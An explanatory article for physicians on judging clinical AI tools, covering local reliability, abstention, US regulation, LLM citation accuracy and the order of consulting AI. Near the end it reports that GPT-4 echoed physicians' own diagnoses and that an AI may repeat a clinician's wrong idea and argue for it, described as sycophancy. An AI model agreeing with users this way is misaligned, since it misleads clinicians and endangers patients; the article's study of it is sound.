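In medicine, matching a patient more closely also leaves fewer past cases, which makes the estimate of the tool's reliability less certain. Matching the woman on heart failure alone might yield 200 of a hospital's past patients, while matching her on heart failure, kidney disease and a recent ulcer might yield 20. If the tool was right for 140 of the 200, its local reliability is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 76%. If it was right for 14 of the 20, its local reliability is also 70%, but the interval runs from about 48% to 85%.

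The groups must also be defined by facts the physician knows at the time. The LLM-based agent MIRA did much better on appendicitis than on pneumonia, but a physician can't use the pneumonia figure while still trying to find out whether the patient has pneumonia. He could use a figure for breathless patients over 70 with heart failure.

Software can also adjust a predicted probability to reflect how reliable the model is for similar patients, so the physician doesn't need a separate reliability score. *Learning Regional Uncertainty to Calibrate Predictive Models in Clinical Settings* describes a method that finds regions of the data where a model is uncertain and makes its predictions there less extreme. The method reduced one measure of misclassification by as much as 16%, but only in simulated data.

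### Five ways of showing an AI's performance

Behzad and colleagues tested their figure on 272 adults in the US, recruited through the online platform Prolific. The participants were not recruited as clinicians, and they predicted people's incomes, a task the researchers chose partly because it needs no expert knowledge. Each participant judged 40 people from a table of facts about them and learned after every decision whether it was correct. The AI was right about 32 of the 40.

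Each participant worked in one of five conditions. The last three columns of the table compare people's odds of following the AI with those of the group that saw only its predictions. A value of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Odds of following when the AI was right | When it was wrong and its confidence was low | When it was wrong and its confidence was high |
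|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.55 | 1.9 |

Telling people the AI's overall accuracy did not detectably improve their decisions. It seems to have made them somewhat more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, although the increases for wrong predictions could be due to chance. This is roughly the opposite of a general warning's effect, which is to make people less likely to follow the AI in both cases.

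Confidence and local reliability helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Only the groups shown one of these signals did significantly better than people without AI, by 4.5 and 3.5 percentage points respectively, or one or two more correct decisions out of 40. They followed correct predictions more often, and wrong ones less often when the signal was low. But a physician who learns to trust a signal will also trust it when it is wrong. When the signal was misleadingly high, both groups were significantly more likely to follow a wrong prediction than people who had seen no signal.

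The results do not show that local reliability is better than a confidence score. The two groups had similar scores and did not differ significantly in how often they followed wrong predictions.

Local reliability should be most useful when an AI is confident about a type of case that it often gets wrong, because the low local figure would then contradict the high confidence. The study could not test this because the researchers selected the cases so that whenever the AI's confidence was above 80%, its accuracy for similar people was above 80% too.

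In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), Wang, Gurney and colleagues draw recommendations for physicians from a 272-participant comparison of five ways of communicating an AI's performance. They describe the localised signal as "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". But in the 2025 results for such cases, people who saw the signal followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction. The signal did less damage than the confidence score, but that difference was within the range of chance.

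It is unclear whether physicians would benefit in the same way. They know far more about their task than the participants knew about strangers' incomes, and they rarely learn within seconds whether a decision was right. The participants did, and that feedback may have taught them how much to rely on the numbers.

### Patients outside the validated population

Some patients differ so much from those a tool was tested on that none of its test results apply to them. The tool can flag these patients with a simple rule, such as checking their age, symptoms and place of care against the developer's limits. It can also use a statistical method that measures how far a patient's data lie from the training data and flags anyone beyond a chosen distance. Behzad and colleagues also mention evidential learning, in which developers generate artificial examples unlike the real data to train a model to report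 high uncertainty on unfamiliar cases. They chose their decision tree partly because evidential learning makes training more complicated.

The simple rule works only if the developer has stated the limits. The AMA's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) advises dermatologists to confirm that an imaging tool for skin cancer covers every site on the body, including the scalp and mucous membranes. The AMA considers it a warning sign if a developer lists no exclusions.

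A distance measure uses only the recorded data, so it can miss something important. If nobody has entered the woman's ulcer, she looks like an ordinary patient with heart failure. The tool can also be right about a patient who is flagged and wrong about one who isn't. The 100 patients with several illnesses in the first example were all part of the tool's own test.

The patient population can also change after a tool is built. Abdelqader and colleagues cite the COVID-19 pandemic, when models built on earlier patients behaved unpredictably. A notice based on age and place of care would not have alerted physicians to the change, since the patients came from the same age groups and hospitals.

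### Tools that withhold an answer

Some software abstains, meaning it gives no answer when its confidence is too low. In the 700-patient example, if the tool abstained for the 100 patients with several illnesses, the accuracy of the answers it did give would rise from 90% to 95%. Whether those 100 patients benefit depends on how well the physician would diagnose them without the tool. If he would diagnose 70 correctly, abstention may protect him from worse advice. If he would diagnose only 50 correctly, he loses the help of a more accurate tool.

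*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, Annals of Internal Medicine, 2025) examines a tool that abstains in ordinary practice. The study covers five weeks in June and July 2024 at Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent-care clinic in California. Patients first answered about 25 questions in a chat. K Health's AI combined the answers with their medical records and suggested diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then saw the patient by video.

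The tool withheld its recommendations because of "low confidence" in 133 of 639 visits with complete records (21%). The software estimated the probability that a patient needed an emergency department, and if the estimate fell in a middle range, it suggested only that the physician consider sending the patient there. "Low confidence" therefore meant uncertainty about how urgent the case was, not about the diagnosis.

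In the 461 remaining visits managed by physicians, Zeltzer and colleagues compared the AI's initial recommendations with the physicians' final decisions. Experienced physicians rated both.

| | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Rated better than the other | 20.8% | 11.3% |

The figures are little help in judging whether abstention worked, because the researchers left out the visits in which the tool abstained. To find out, they would have had to score the recommendations it withheld. If those were as good as the others, the physicians lost useful advice in a fifth of visits. Arman Shahriar, then completing his training in internal medicine, wanted to know what determines the tool's confidence. He also pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* that the tool had no recommendation in more than one visit in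 five, even though the clinic handled simple complaints in a simple setting.

Abstention also did not remove every dangerous error. The raters judged 2.8% of the recommendations, about 13 visits, potentially harmful, and all of these came from cases in which the tool was confident enough to answer. In one error the raters described, the AI overlooked a history of heart failure in a patient who coughed at night and was breathless when lying down.

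The comparison has weaknesses. The raters knew which recommendations came from the AI, K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the rating. Physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's suggestions, and nobody knows how many did, so the results can't show how the advice affected their decisions.

The breakdown by symptom is closer to what a physician in that clinic could use.

| Symptoms | Visits | AI rated better | Physician rated better |
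|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary | 89 | 40.8% | 9.2% |
| Respiratory | 299 | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Vaginal | 33 | 14.4% | 14.4% |

If these figures hold, a physician should think harder before rejecting the tool's advice on a urinary infection than on a cough. For vaginal symptoms, the confidence interval around each 14.4% runs from 6.7% to 28.0%, which is too wide to favour either side. The clinic could make the figures more precise by counting more cases.

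### Who has to supply this information

Developers know what data they trained a tool on, and hospitals hold records of their patients' outcomes. Physicians depend on both for this information, but US law currently gives them only a limited right to it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 act of Congress exempts some decision-support software. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaces one issued on 6 January, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The exemption covers software that advises health professionals, so a tool that gives treatment advice to patients doesn't qualify. The software must also let professionals independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily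 on it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out these criteria.

For that review, the FDA recommends that developers disclose the tool's intended use, patient population and required inputs, and explain in plain language how they built and validated it, according to the law firm Frier Levitt's summary of the guidance. A physician could use this information to notice that a patient falls outside the population. For a patient within it, the physician would still need results from similar patients to know how reliable the tool is.

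The FDA's 2026 guidance relaxes some earlier limits. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, it more explicitly permits software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA has also removed most of the language that automatically excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption. But it will still consider urgency when it judges whether a professional can really review the basis of a recommendation, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. In an emergency department, for example, a physician may have the validation summary but no time to read it.

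Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued the January revision without asking for public comment, and that the text never specifically mentions AI.

Software that does need FDA review may not have much better evidence behind it. Abdelqader and colleagues cite an analysis of FDA-cleared AI devices. The evidence for most of them came from retrospective studies at a single site, with limited information about the patients or how the device might fail.

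Rules on health-record software went further for a time. Under a rule called HTI-1, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies such software in the US, required developers to document the predictive tools in certified systems. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, an unofficial handbook, counts 31 items for each tool. According to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, the rule was meant to give clinicians a consistent set of facts for judging an algorithm's validity, fairness and safety.

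ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes all 31 required items and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Hospitals that want the information will have to require it in their contracts. Developers may still have obligations under FDA rules and anti-discrimination law, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

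ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. That argument has some force, because a busy physician is unlikely to open a long fact sheet, and Behzad and colleagues found no detectable benefit from telling people a tool's overall accuracy. But hospitals can use the fact sheets even if physicians never read them, for example to check whether a tool's training patients resembled their own. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

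The European Union's AI Act places duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postpones those duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### What one physician can find out

The AMA wrote its evaluation guide for physicians without deep technical expertise and updated it in February 2026. The guide centres on model cards, which are standardised summaries of a tool's purpose, data, performance and limits. HTI-5 will no longer require these cards. The table sorts some of the AMA's questions by who can answer them.

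| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| What is the tool for, and who should use it? | The physician, if the label is specific |
| Has the FDA cleared or approved it? | The physician |
| Do the training data represent my patients? | The developer, with the hospital's own patient figures for comparison |
| What counted as the correct answer in training and testing? | The developer |
| How well does it perform in settings like mine, and for each group of patients? | The hospital, from its own records |
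| In which situations does it tend to fail? | The developer and hospitals that pool their error reports |
| Has its performance changed since an update? | The hospital and the developer |

Abdelqader and colleagues offer a shorter list of seven questions, which a clinician can work through in the time it takes to read an abstract. Some need no data, such as what decision an alert is supposed to change. If nobody knows, the physician has still learned something useful about the tool. For risk alerts and diagnostic suggestions, Abdelqader and colleagues also call for local validation and monitoring by patient group, which an institution should handle.

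Personal experience is a poor substitute because one physician sees too few cases. Suppose he receives 20 alerts from the tool in the first table, in a clinic where 2% of patients have the disease. About three alerts should be correct, but by chance he could see none or six. A much better tool, with 30% of its alerts correct, would average six. After 20 alerts, he could therefore mistake either tool for the other. He also wouldn't learn which patients with the disease the tool had missed unless the hospital traced them.

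## Checking the sources and explanations an AI gives

Physicians who have no reliability figures for patients like theirs can still examine the answer itself. The most common concrete advice is to check its sources, and many physicians already do. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (2026), primary care physicians in the US and the Netherlands described rereading an answer, going by gut feeling, asking the model further questions and looking at its references. Seeing references gave them a sense of security, but whether that is justified depends on how the references got into the answer.

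### How an LLM finds and cites documents

Many medical tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives what it finds to the LLM. Developers split guidelines, papers and textbooks into short passages, and the software converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a physician asks a question, the software converts it the same way and picks the passages with the closest numbers. The LLM receives these passages along with the question, writes an answer and marks which passages it used.

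This search finds text that resembles the question but may not answer it. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts examine each stage of the process for 200 questions answered by GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one statement that a correct answer had to contain. Of the 16 passages retrieved per question, only 22% were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were.

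With retrieval, GPT-4o cited more irrelevant passages (2.6 per answer) than relevant ones (1.8). About a tenth of its references weren't among the retrieved passages, and the researchers couldn't trace 13% of those. The share of its answers with no factual error fell from 68% without retrieval to 62% with it. Removing irrelevant passages and rewriting the search query improved both models' scores on harder tests, so part of the problem is how developers build the search.

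GPT-4o's statements were almost as accurate when it cited an irrelevant passage (95.2% true) as when it cited a relevant one (97.1%). Llama's accuracy differed more, at 85.5% with irrelevant passages and 93.8% with relevant ones. A physician who finds that a strong model has cited an irrelevant passage therefore has only weak evidence that the claim is false.

### Real papers that do not support the claim

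Early LLMs were notorious for inventing references, but models that can search a database of papers now rarely do. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked 4,863 citations that AI models gave when answering open research questions in biomedicine, and only 0.7% led to no paper. Another LLM judged that 15.9% of the rest led to a paper that did not support the claim, and a second LLM judge from a different family put the figure at 10.6%. In one case, a model correctly reported that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective but cited a study of eye disease that never mentions a vaccine.

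A cited paper can also be on the right subject without containing the claim. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), GPT-4.1 compared 200 claims about rare diseases with the abstracts cited for them. The abstract directly supported 53% of the claims and contradicted 1%. For the other 46%, the abstract was on topic but did not state the claim, although the full paper may have. In one of the two contradictions, the system had supported a claim about Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that develops over days, by citing a review of chronic inflammatory demyelinating polyneuropathy (CIDP), a related disease that develops over months.

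Even a sentence in a cited source that matches the AI's claim can mislead out of context. *Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations* (2025) reports that Gemini answered a question about knee surgery by citing a paper's hypothesis as if it were a finding.

Checking that the author, title and year are correct does not reveal these errors. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026) found these details fully correct in 49.34% of citations on orthopaedic questions, counting even a typing error as a failure. The study treats that figure as an upper limit on the share of reliable citations, since a perfectly formatted citation may be unrelated to the claim.

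### What 46 physicians did with the citations

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how physicians use citations when they read them. Their system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook. If a model rates the passages as insufficient, CORA rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds in total. It then gives the ten best passages to an LLM, which must answer from them alone and list the ones it used.

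The 46 participants worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and all but three had finished their specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For every question, they first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer. This produced 736 pairs of decisions.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight scored the same and one did worse.

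The next table covers the 219 decisions in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

| | CORA right, physician wrong at first | CORA wrong, physician right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Physician thought a citation supported CORA's answer | Adopted CORA's answer in 93 of 121 (76.9%) | Kept own answer in 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| Physician thought no citation supported it | Adopted CORA's answer in 17 of 50 (34.0%) | Kept own answer in 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
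| All | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

When a citation seemed to support the answer, physicians adopted more right advice and resisted much less of the wrong advice. (The right-hand column accounts for only 17 of the 23 right answers that physicians gave up. The published figures don't explain the other six.)

The table also shows that this kind of checking was a weak test of whether CORA was right. A citation seemed supportive in 71% of the disagreements in which CORA was right (121 of 171) and in 48% of those in which it was wrong (23 of 48). The ratio of these figures is about 1.5, so apparent support raised the odds that CORA was right by only about half. A diagnostic test that weak would rarely change a physician's mind, yet apparent support more than doubled physicians' acceptance of correct advice.

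A missing citation was also a poor reason to reject the advice. When physicians saw no support, CORA was right in 50 of 75 disagreements. By mostly keeping their own answers, they kept 23 right answers but missed 33 corrections. If they had followed CORA every time, they would have been right in 171 of the 219 disagreements instead of 141. That doesn't make always following the AI a good policy for every tool or decision, but it shows how little the physicians gained from judging the citations.

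The study has several limitations. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. Physicians who were unsure of their first answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change their minds, in which case the citation did not cause the change. The two groups with wrong advice contain only 23 and 25 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17% to 53%. No group answered the questions twice without AI, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from seeing the questions a second time.

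The questions were multiple-choice and came from existing tests. The researchers used only those for which CORA's search had found enough evidence, fewer than half of the full set. The answers came from Llama-4 Scout, which a hospital can run on its own computers but is weaker than the leading models. With GPT-5, CORA answered 93.0% of the same set of test questions correctly. A better model would give physicians less wrong advice to resist, though they might also become less practised at resisting it.

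The study also tested a narrow form of checking. The researchers highlighted sentences relevant to the question, so physicians were unlikely to miss them, but withheld the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that a source's reputation would not affect the ratings. The physicians could judge whether the words supported the answer, but couldn't look up the source or see what else had been published.

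Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. In a clinic, however, a source can support a wrong answer if it is outdated or describes different patients. A physician who checks only whether the source supports the answer would miss both problems.

### Whether explanations help physicians catch errors

Some tools give an explanation instead of a source, or as well as one. The best-known trial of explanations predates the wide use of LLMs. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial, which ran from April 2022 to January 2023. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read cases of acute respiratory failure and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, 73.0% of their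 diagnoses were right.

The clinicians then saw predictions from an ordinary model for some cases and from a deliberately biased one for others. Half also saw heatmaps, which explain a prediction by colouring the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced the model. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which should have alerted a careful reader.

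| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmap recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial does not prove that heatmaps are useless against bias, but even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave 4.1 points lost. A smaller experiment suggests that heatmap-like explanations also add little to ordinary models. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, reports that AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding such an explanation raised it to 88.5%, a further gain too small to rule out chance.

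A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not why they mattered. LLMs can give explanations in words, which physicians might find easier to test against what they know. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The ranges in the table cover both cases in which GPT-4's explanation was right and cases in which it was wrong.

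| GPT-4's output | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

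Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. They followed a right diagnosis 94.0% of the time when the reasoning was wrong and 90.8% of the time when it was right. If they had been checking the steps, they would probably have followed the diagnosis less often when the reasoning was wrong.

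GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so part of the benefit came from better advice. It got 16 of 20 diagnoses right that way, compared with 15 for the brief output and 13 for the first item on the list. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three outputs were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect, but that analysis left out many of the cases where the AI's help mattered most.

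The result for the list of five is the worrying one because physicians learn to make similar lists themselves. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete and discourages doctors from considering diseases that aren't on it. However, the three outputs were wrong about different cases. The radiologists also gave no initial diagnosis of their own, so some who "followed" a wrong diagnosis may have reached it independently.

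### Looking for reasons the answer could be wrong

A physician can form an opinion of an AI's sources without looking at them. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked 149 US physicians to compare pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, and three general LLMs. In the main analysis, physicians saw only the text of the answers, without citations. They still preferred OpenEvidence for the quality of its sources, with wins exceeding losses by 38.8 percentage points, so they must have judged the sources from the prose. Physicians who rated the same pair agreed little more than would be expected by chance on which answer was easier to verify.

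A stricter check starts from the ways the answer could be wrong. Based on the errors described so far, a physician could open the cited passage, compare its patients with the patient at hand, check the source's date, and search for evidence against the recommendation.

A treatment question shows how the steps work. In this hypothetical case, a physician has diagnosed Guillain-Barré syndrome in a 58-year-old man whose legs have been weakening for six days. The physician asks an LLM whether to give corticosteroids, which suppress the immune system. The LLM recommends them and cites a review of CIDP, repeating the mix-up described in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*.

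He first opens the passage and finds the sentence the recommendation depends on, which reports that corticosteroids improved strength in patients with inflammatory nerve disease. This is a result, not a hypothesis, so the citation passes this first check. A physician who stopped here, as CORA's users had to, might well rate the citation as supportive.

Next he compares the review's patients with his own. They had grown weaker over at least two months, but his patient has been ill for only six days. The review therefore does not support treating this man with corticosteroids. The recommendation could still be right, just as the vaccine figure was right even though the eye study did not support it.

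The third check is the date, because a review can describe the right patients and still predate a trial that changed the treatment. The physician checks the year of publication and looks for a newer version. Since this review covers the wrong disease anyway, he turns to a current guideline on Guillain-Barré syndrome.

Finally, he searches outside the LLM for evidence against the recommendation, using terms such as "Guillain-Barré", "corticosteroids" and "no benefit". This matters even when the citation is accurate, because an LLM that cites one favourable study may have left out three unfavourable ones. Here he finds that corticosteroids are a standard treatment for CIDP, but in trials they did not speed recovery from Guillain-Barré syndrome when given alone. The usual treatments are immunoglobulin (antibodies from donors' blood) or plasma exchange, which removes harmful antibodies from the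 patient's blood.

Now suppose the LLM had recommended immunoglobulin and cited the same review. The citation would fail the second check in the same way, but the last check would confirm the advice, since immunoglobulin works in both diseases. A physician who rejected the recommendation because of its citation would make the same mistake that made CORA's users miss 33 corrections. A physician who finds a bad citation should check other sources before deciding whether to accept the recommendation.

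Searching for contrary evidence can mislead, because someone who looks hard enough can find a paper against almost any treatment, and a physician who dislikes the AI's advice may stop at the first one. He should give a current guideline or a randomised trial more weight than a single case report. The four steps are also based on errors known to occur, not on a trial of the procedure. Chanda and colleagues tested only part of the first step.

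Software could make the second and third steps much quicker. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links each medical claim to a record of the exact source text, its year and version, the target population, any applicable threshold and the certainty of the evidence. The benchmark uses these records to score LLMs. If a clinical tool had displayed the same facts beside each citation, the physician in the example would have seen "CIDP" without opening the review.

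### A 30-minute workshop on checking

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Stephenson, Daum and colleagues (2026) describe a workshop that teaches this kind of checking to internal medicine residents at the Mayo Clinic. They ran it six times between July and December 2025 in place of a session on reading research papers.

After ten minutes on the limits of LLMs and how to write prompts, the residents spent ten minutes putting a fictional patient's case to an LLM of their choice and comparing answers in small groups. The answers often differed, and it wasn't always obvious which was right. The instructor then spent eight minutes teaching the residents to test an answer's consistency by rephrasing the question and asking the model about its uncertainty, to compare its claims with guidelines or the linked papers, and to ask whether the result suits the patient's circumstances and values.

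The first part is the weakest, since a consistent answer can still be wrong. Asking a model to justify its answer produces another explanation, and the radiologists in Spitzer's study followed correct diagnoses just as readily when the explanation was wrong.

The workshop's most useful idea is that scrutiny should increase with clinical risk. The residents learned to read and edit the output for low-risk tasks, such as drafting a patient leaflet, but to treat a diagnosis or treatment suggestion as a hypothesis and verify it before acting. Physicians can use this rule to decide where to focus their effort, which they can't do with general caution such as the workshop's slogan, "Trust, but verify".

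Stephenson and colleagues evaluated the workshop with anonymous surveys immediately before and after it. Of 72 eligible residents, 53 completed the first survey and 44 completed the second.

| Residents who agreed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Confident that they can critically appraise AI output | 60.4% | 79.5% |
| Concerned about inaccurate predictions | 69.8% | 88.6% |
| Trust AI-based clinical tools | 60.4% | 65.9% |

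These are opinions, and nobody tested whether the residents could tell a right answer from a wrong one, or whether they checked anything the following week. The researchers also couldn't match the two surveys person by person, so the changes may partly reflect which residents stayed to answer the second one. More confidence would be harmful if the residents' skill had not improved, though their increased concern about errors makes harm less likely.

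### How long checking takes

The published times vary with the depth of the check. Chanda and colleagues expected their 16 questions to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes each, with the relevant sentences already highlighted. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians took a median of 127 seconds to compare two answers, and most of them had no citations to open. Full fact-checking is slower. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* (2026), evaluating LLM answers to each review's background questions took 10 to 60 minutes, and most of the models gave no references.

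Suppose that opening the passage, comparing the patients and checking the date takes two minutes, and searching for contrary evidence takes another eight. A physician who consults an LLM 15 times a day would need two and a half hours to check every answer in full. If he fully checked three answers and did only the two-minute check on the other twelve, he would need 54 minutes, still more than many clinics could spare. The full check makes most sense when the answer would change a treatment and a mistake would be hard to reverse, as with a blood thinner for the 71-year-old woman with a recent ulcer. He can skip even the two-minute check when the answer won't affect what he does.

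Automated checking could reduce the burden. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduced SourceCheckup, a program that splits an answer into separate statements and uses an LLM to judge whether the cited sources support them. Its judgments agreed with the consensus of three physicians 88% of the time. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a similar method that also corrects the answer. It cites a randomised study in which clinicians trusted recommendations much more when each claim came with a link to a guideline. But CORA's users also trusted answers more when a citation seemed to support them, and in 15 cases such a citation led them to give up a right answer.

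Chanda and colleagues propose designs to help physicians recognize when to doubt a citation. A tool could warn that its search found little, or indicate whether a source proves the answer or merely concerns the same disease. To test such designs, they suggest pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them, or only match the topic, and with no passages at all.

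## When to consult the AI and what to do when it disagrees

A physician can check an AI's answer only after reading it, and by then it may already have changed how he sees the patient. He can limit this influence by forming his own view first, but that has drawbacks too. Whether he forms his view before or after consulting the AI, he will sometimes disagree with it and need a way to decide what to do.

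### What each order protects and costs

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If an LLM lists a clot first for the breathless 71-year-old woman, her physician may ask about swollen legs and long flights and forget to ask about fever. If he has settled on pneumonia before consulting the LLM, he may read its answer mainly for reasons to dismiss it.

Physicians who make their own diagnosis before consulting the AI will at least notice when it disagrees with them. They also keep practising diagnosis without help, which matters most for trainees. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant*, a paper on medical training, suggests that learners who consult AI first may slip into passively checking its suggestions, but presents this as a concept, not an established effect.

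Seeing the AI's answer first can save time, and it may alert the physician to a disease he would have missed, early enough to ask the patient about it. His first view is worth protecting only if it is reasonably good. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians without AI chose an optimal treatment in only 106 of 225 decisions.

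### A trial of both orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 US physicians, 39 of them still in training. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Physicians in an earlier trial had gained little from using GPT-4 on the same cases.

The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, compare its diagnoses with the physician's, criticise both and invite discussion. One group of 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before answering. A second group of 43 first answered using conventional resources such as medical databases and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response and revised their answers if they wished.

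| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before using AI (first answers of the second group) | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point lead for using AI as a first opinion could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This was a secondary measure, so it is weaker evidence than a difference in the total score would be.

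In the group that answered first, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physicians consulted the AI and fell in 12. The AI-first group recorded no answers beforehand, so the trial can't show which order better protects physicians against wrong advice. The physicians also received little wrong advice, since the AI did well on these cases.

The AI was prone to anchoring too. Everett and colleagues compared 29 of its analyses from each group, matched by case. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 1 of 29 comparisons when it had not seen the physician's answers, and in 14 of 29 when it had. This happened even though the AI was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's input. Everett and colleagues link this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users that can come from the same training on people's ratings that rewards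 a confident tone. The comparison was exploratory and covered only two of the six cases.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes how a physician can influence an AI's answer by sharing his own idea. The answer may improve if the idea is right, but if it is wrong, the AI may repeat the mistake and add arguments for it.

A physician can keep his opinion and the LLM's independent by writing down his own answer first, giving the LLM only the facts of the case, and then comparing the two answers. Neither group in the trial was asked to work this way, so the benefit is unproven. The facts he selects can still reveal his opinion. If he suspects pneumonia, he may type that the woman has a cough and leave out her swollen calf.

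### Fifty-two studies that favour seeing both at once

Peng Liu and colleagues analysed data from 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to their abstract, which Fitton (2025) posted on the website of the health information network HIFA, clinicians gained more when they reviewed the case and the AI's output together than when they made a judgment first. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians and AI together rarely achieved full complementarity, which means doing better than either the clinician or the AI alone (*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*).

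This fits Everett's results better than it first appears. The AI-first physicians saw the case and the AI's answer together, which is close to Liu's simultaneous mode, and they had the higher average of the two groups. If the true advantage is about three points, a trial the size of Everett's would usually be too small to detect it.

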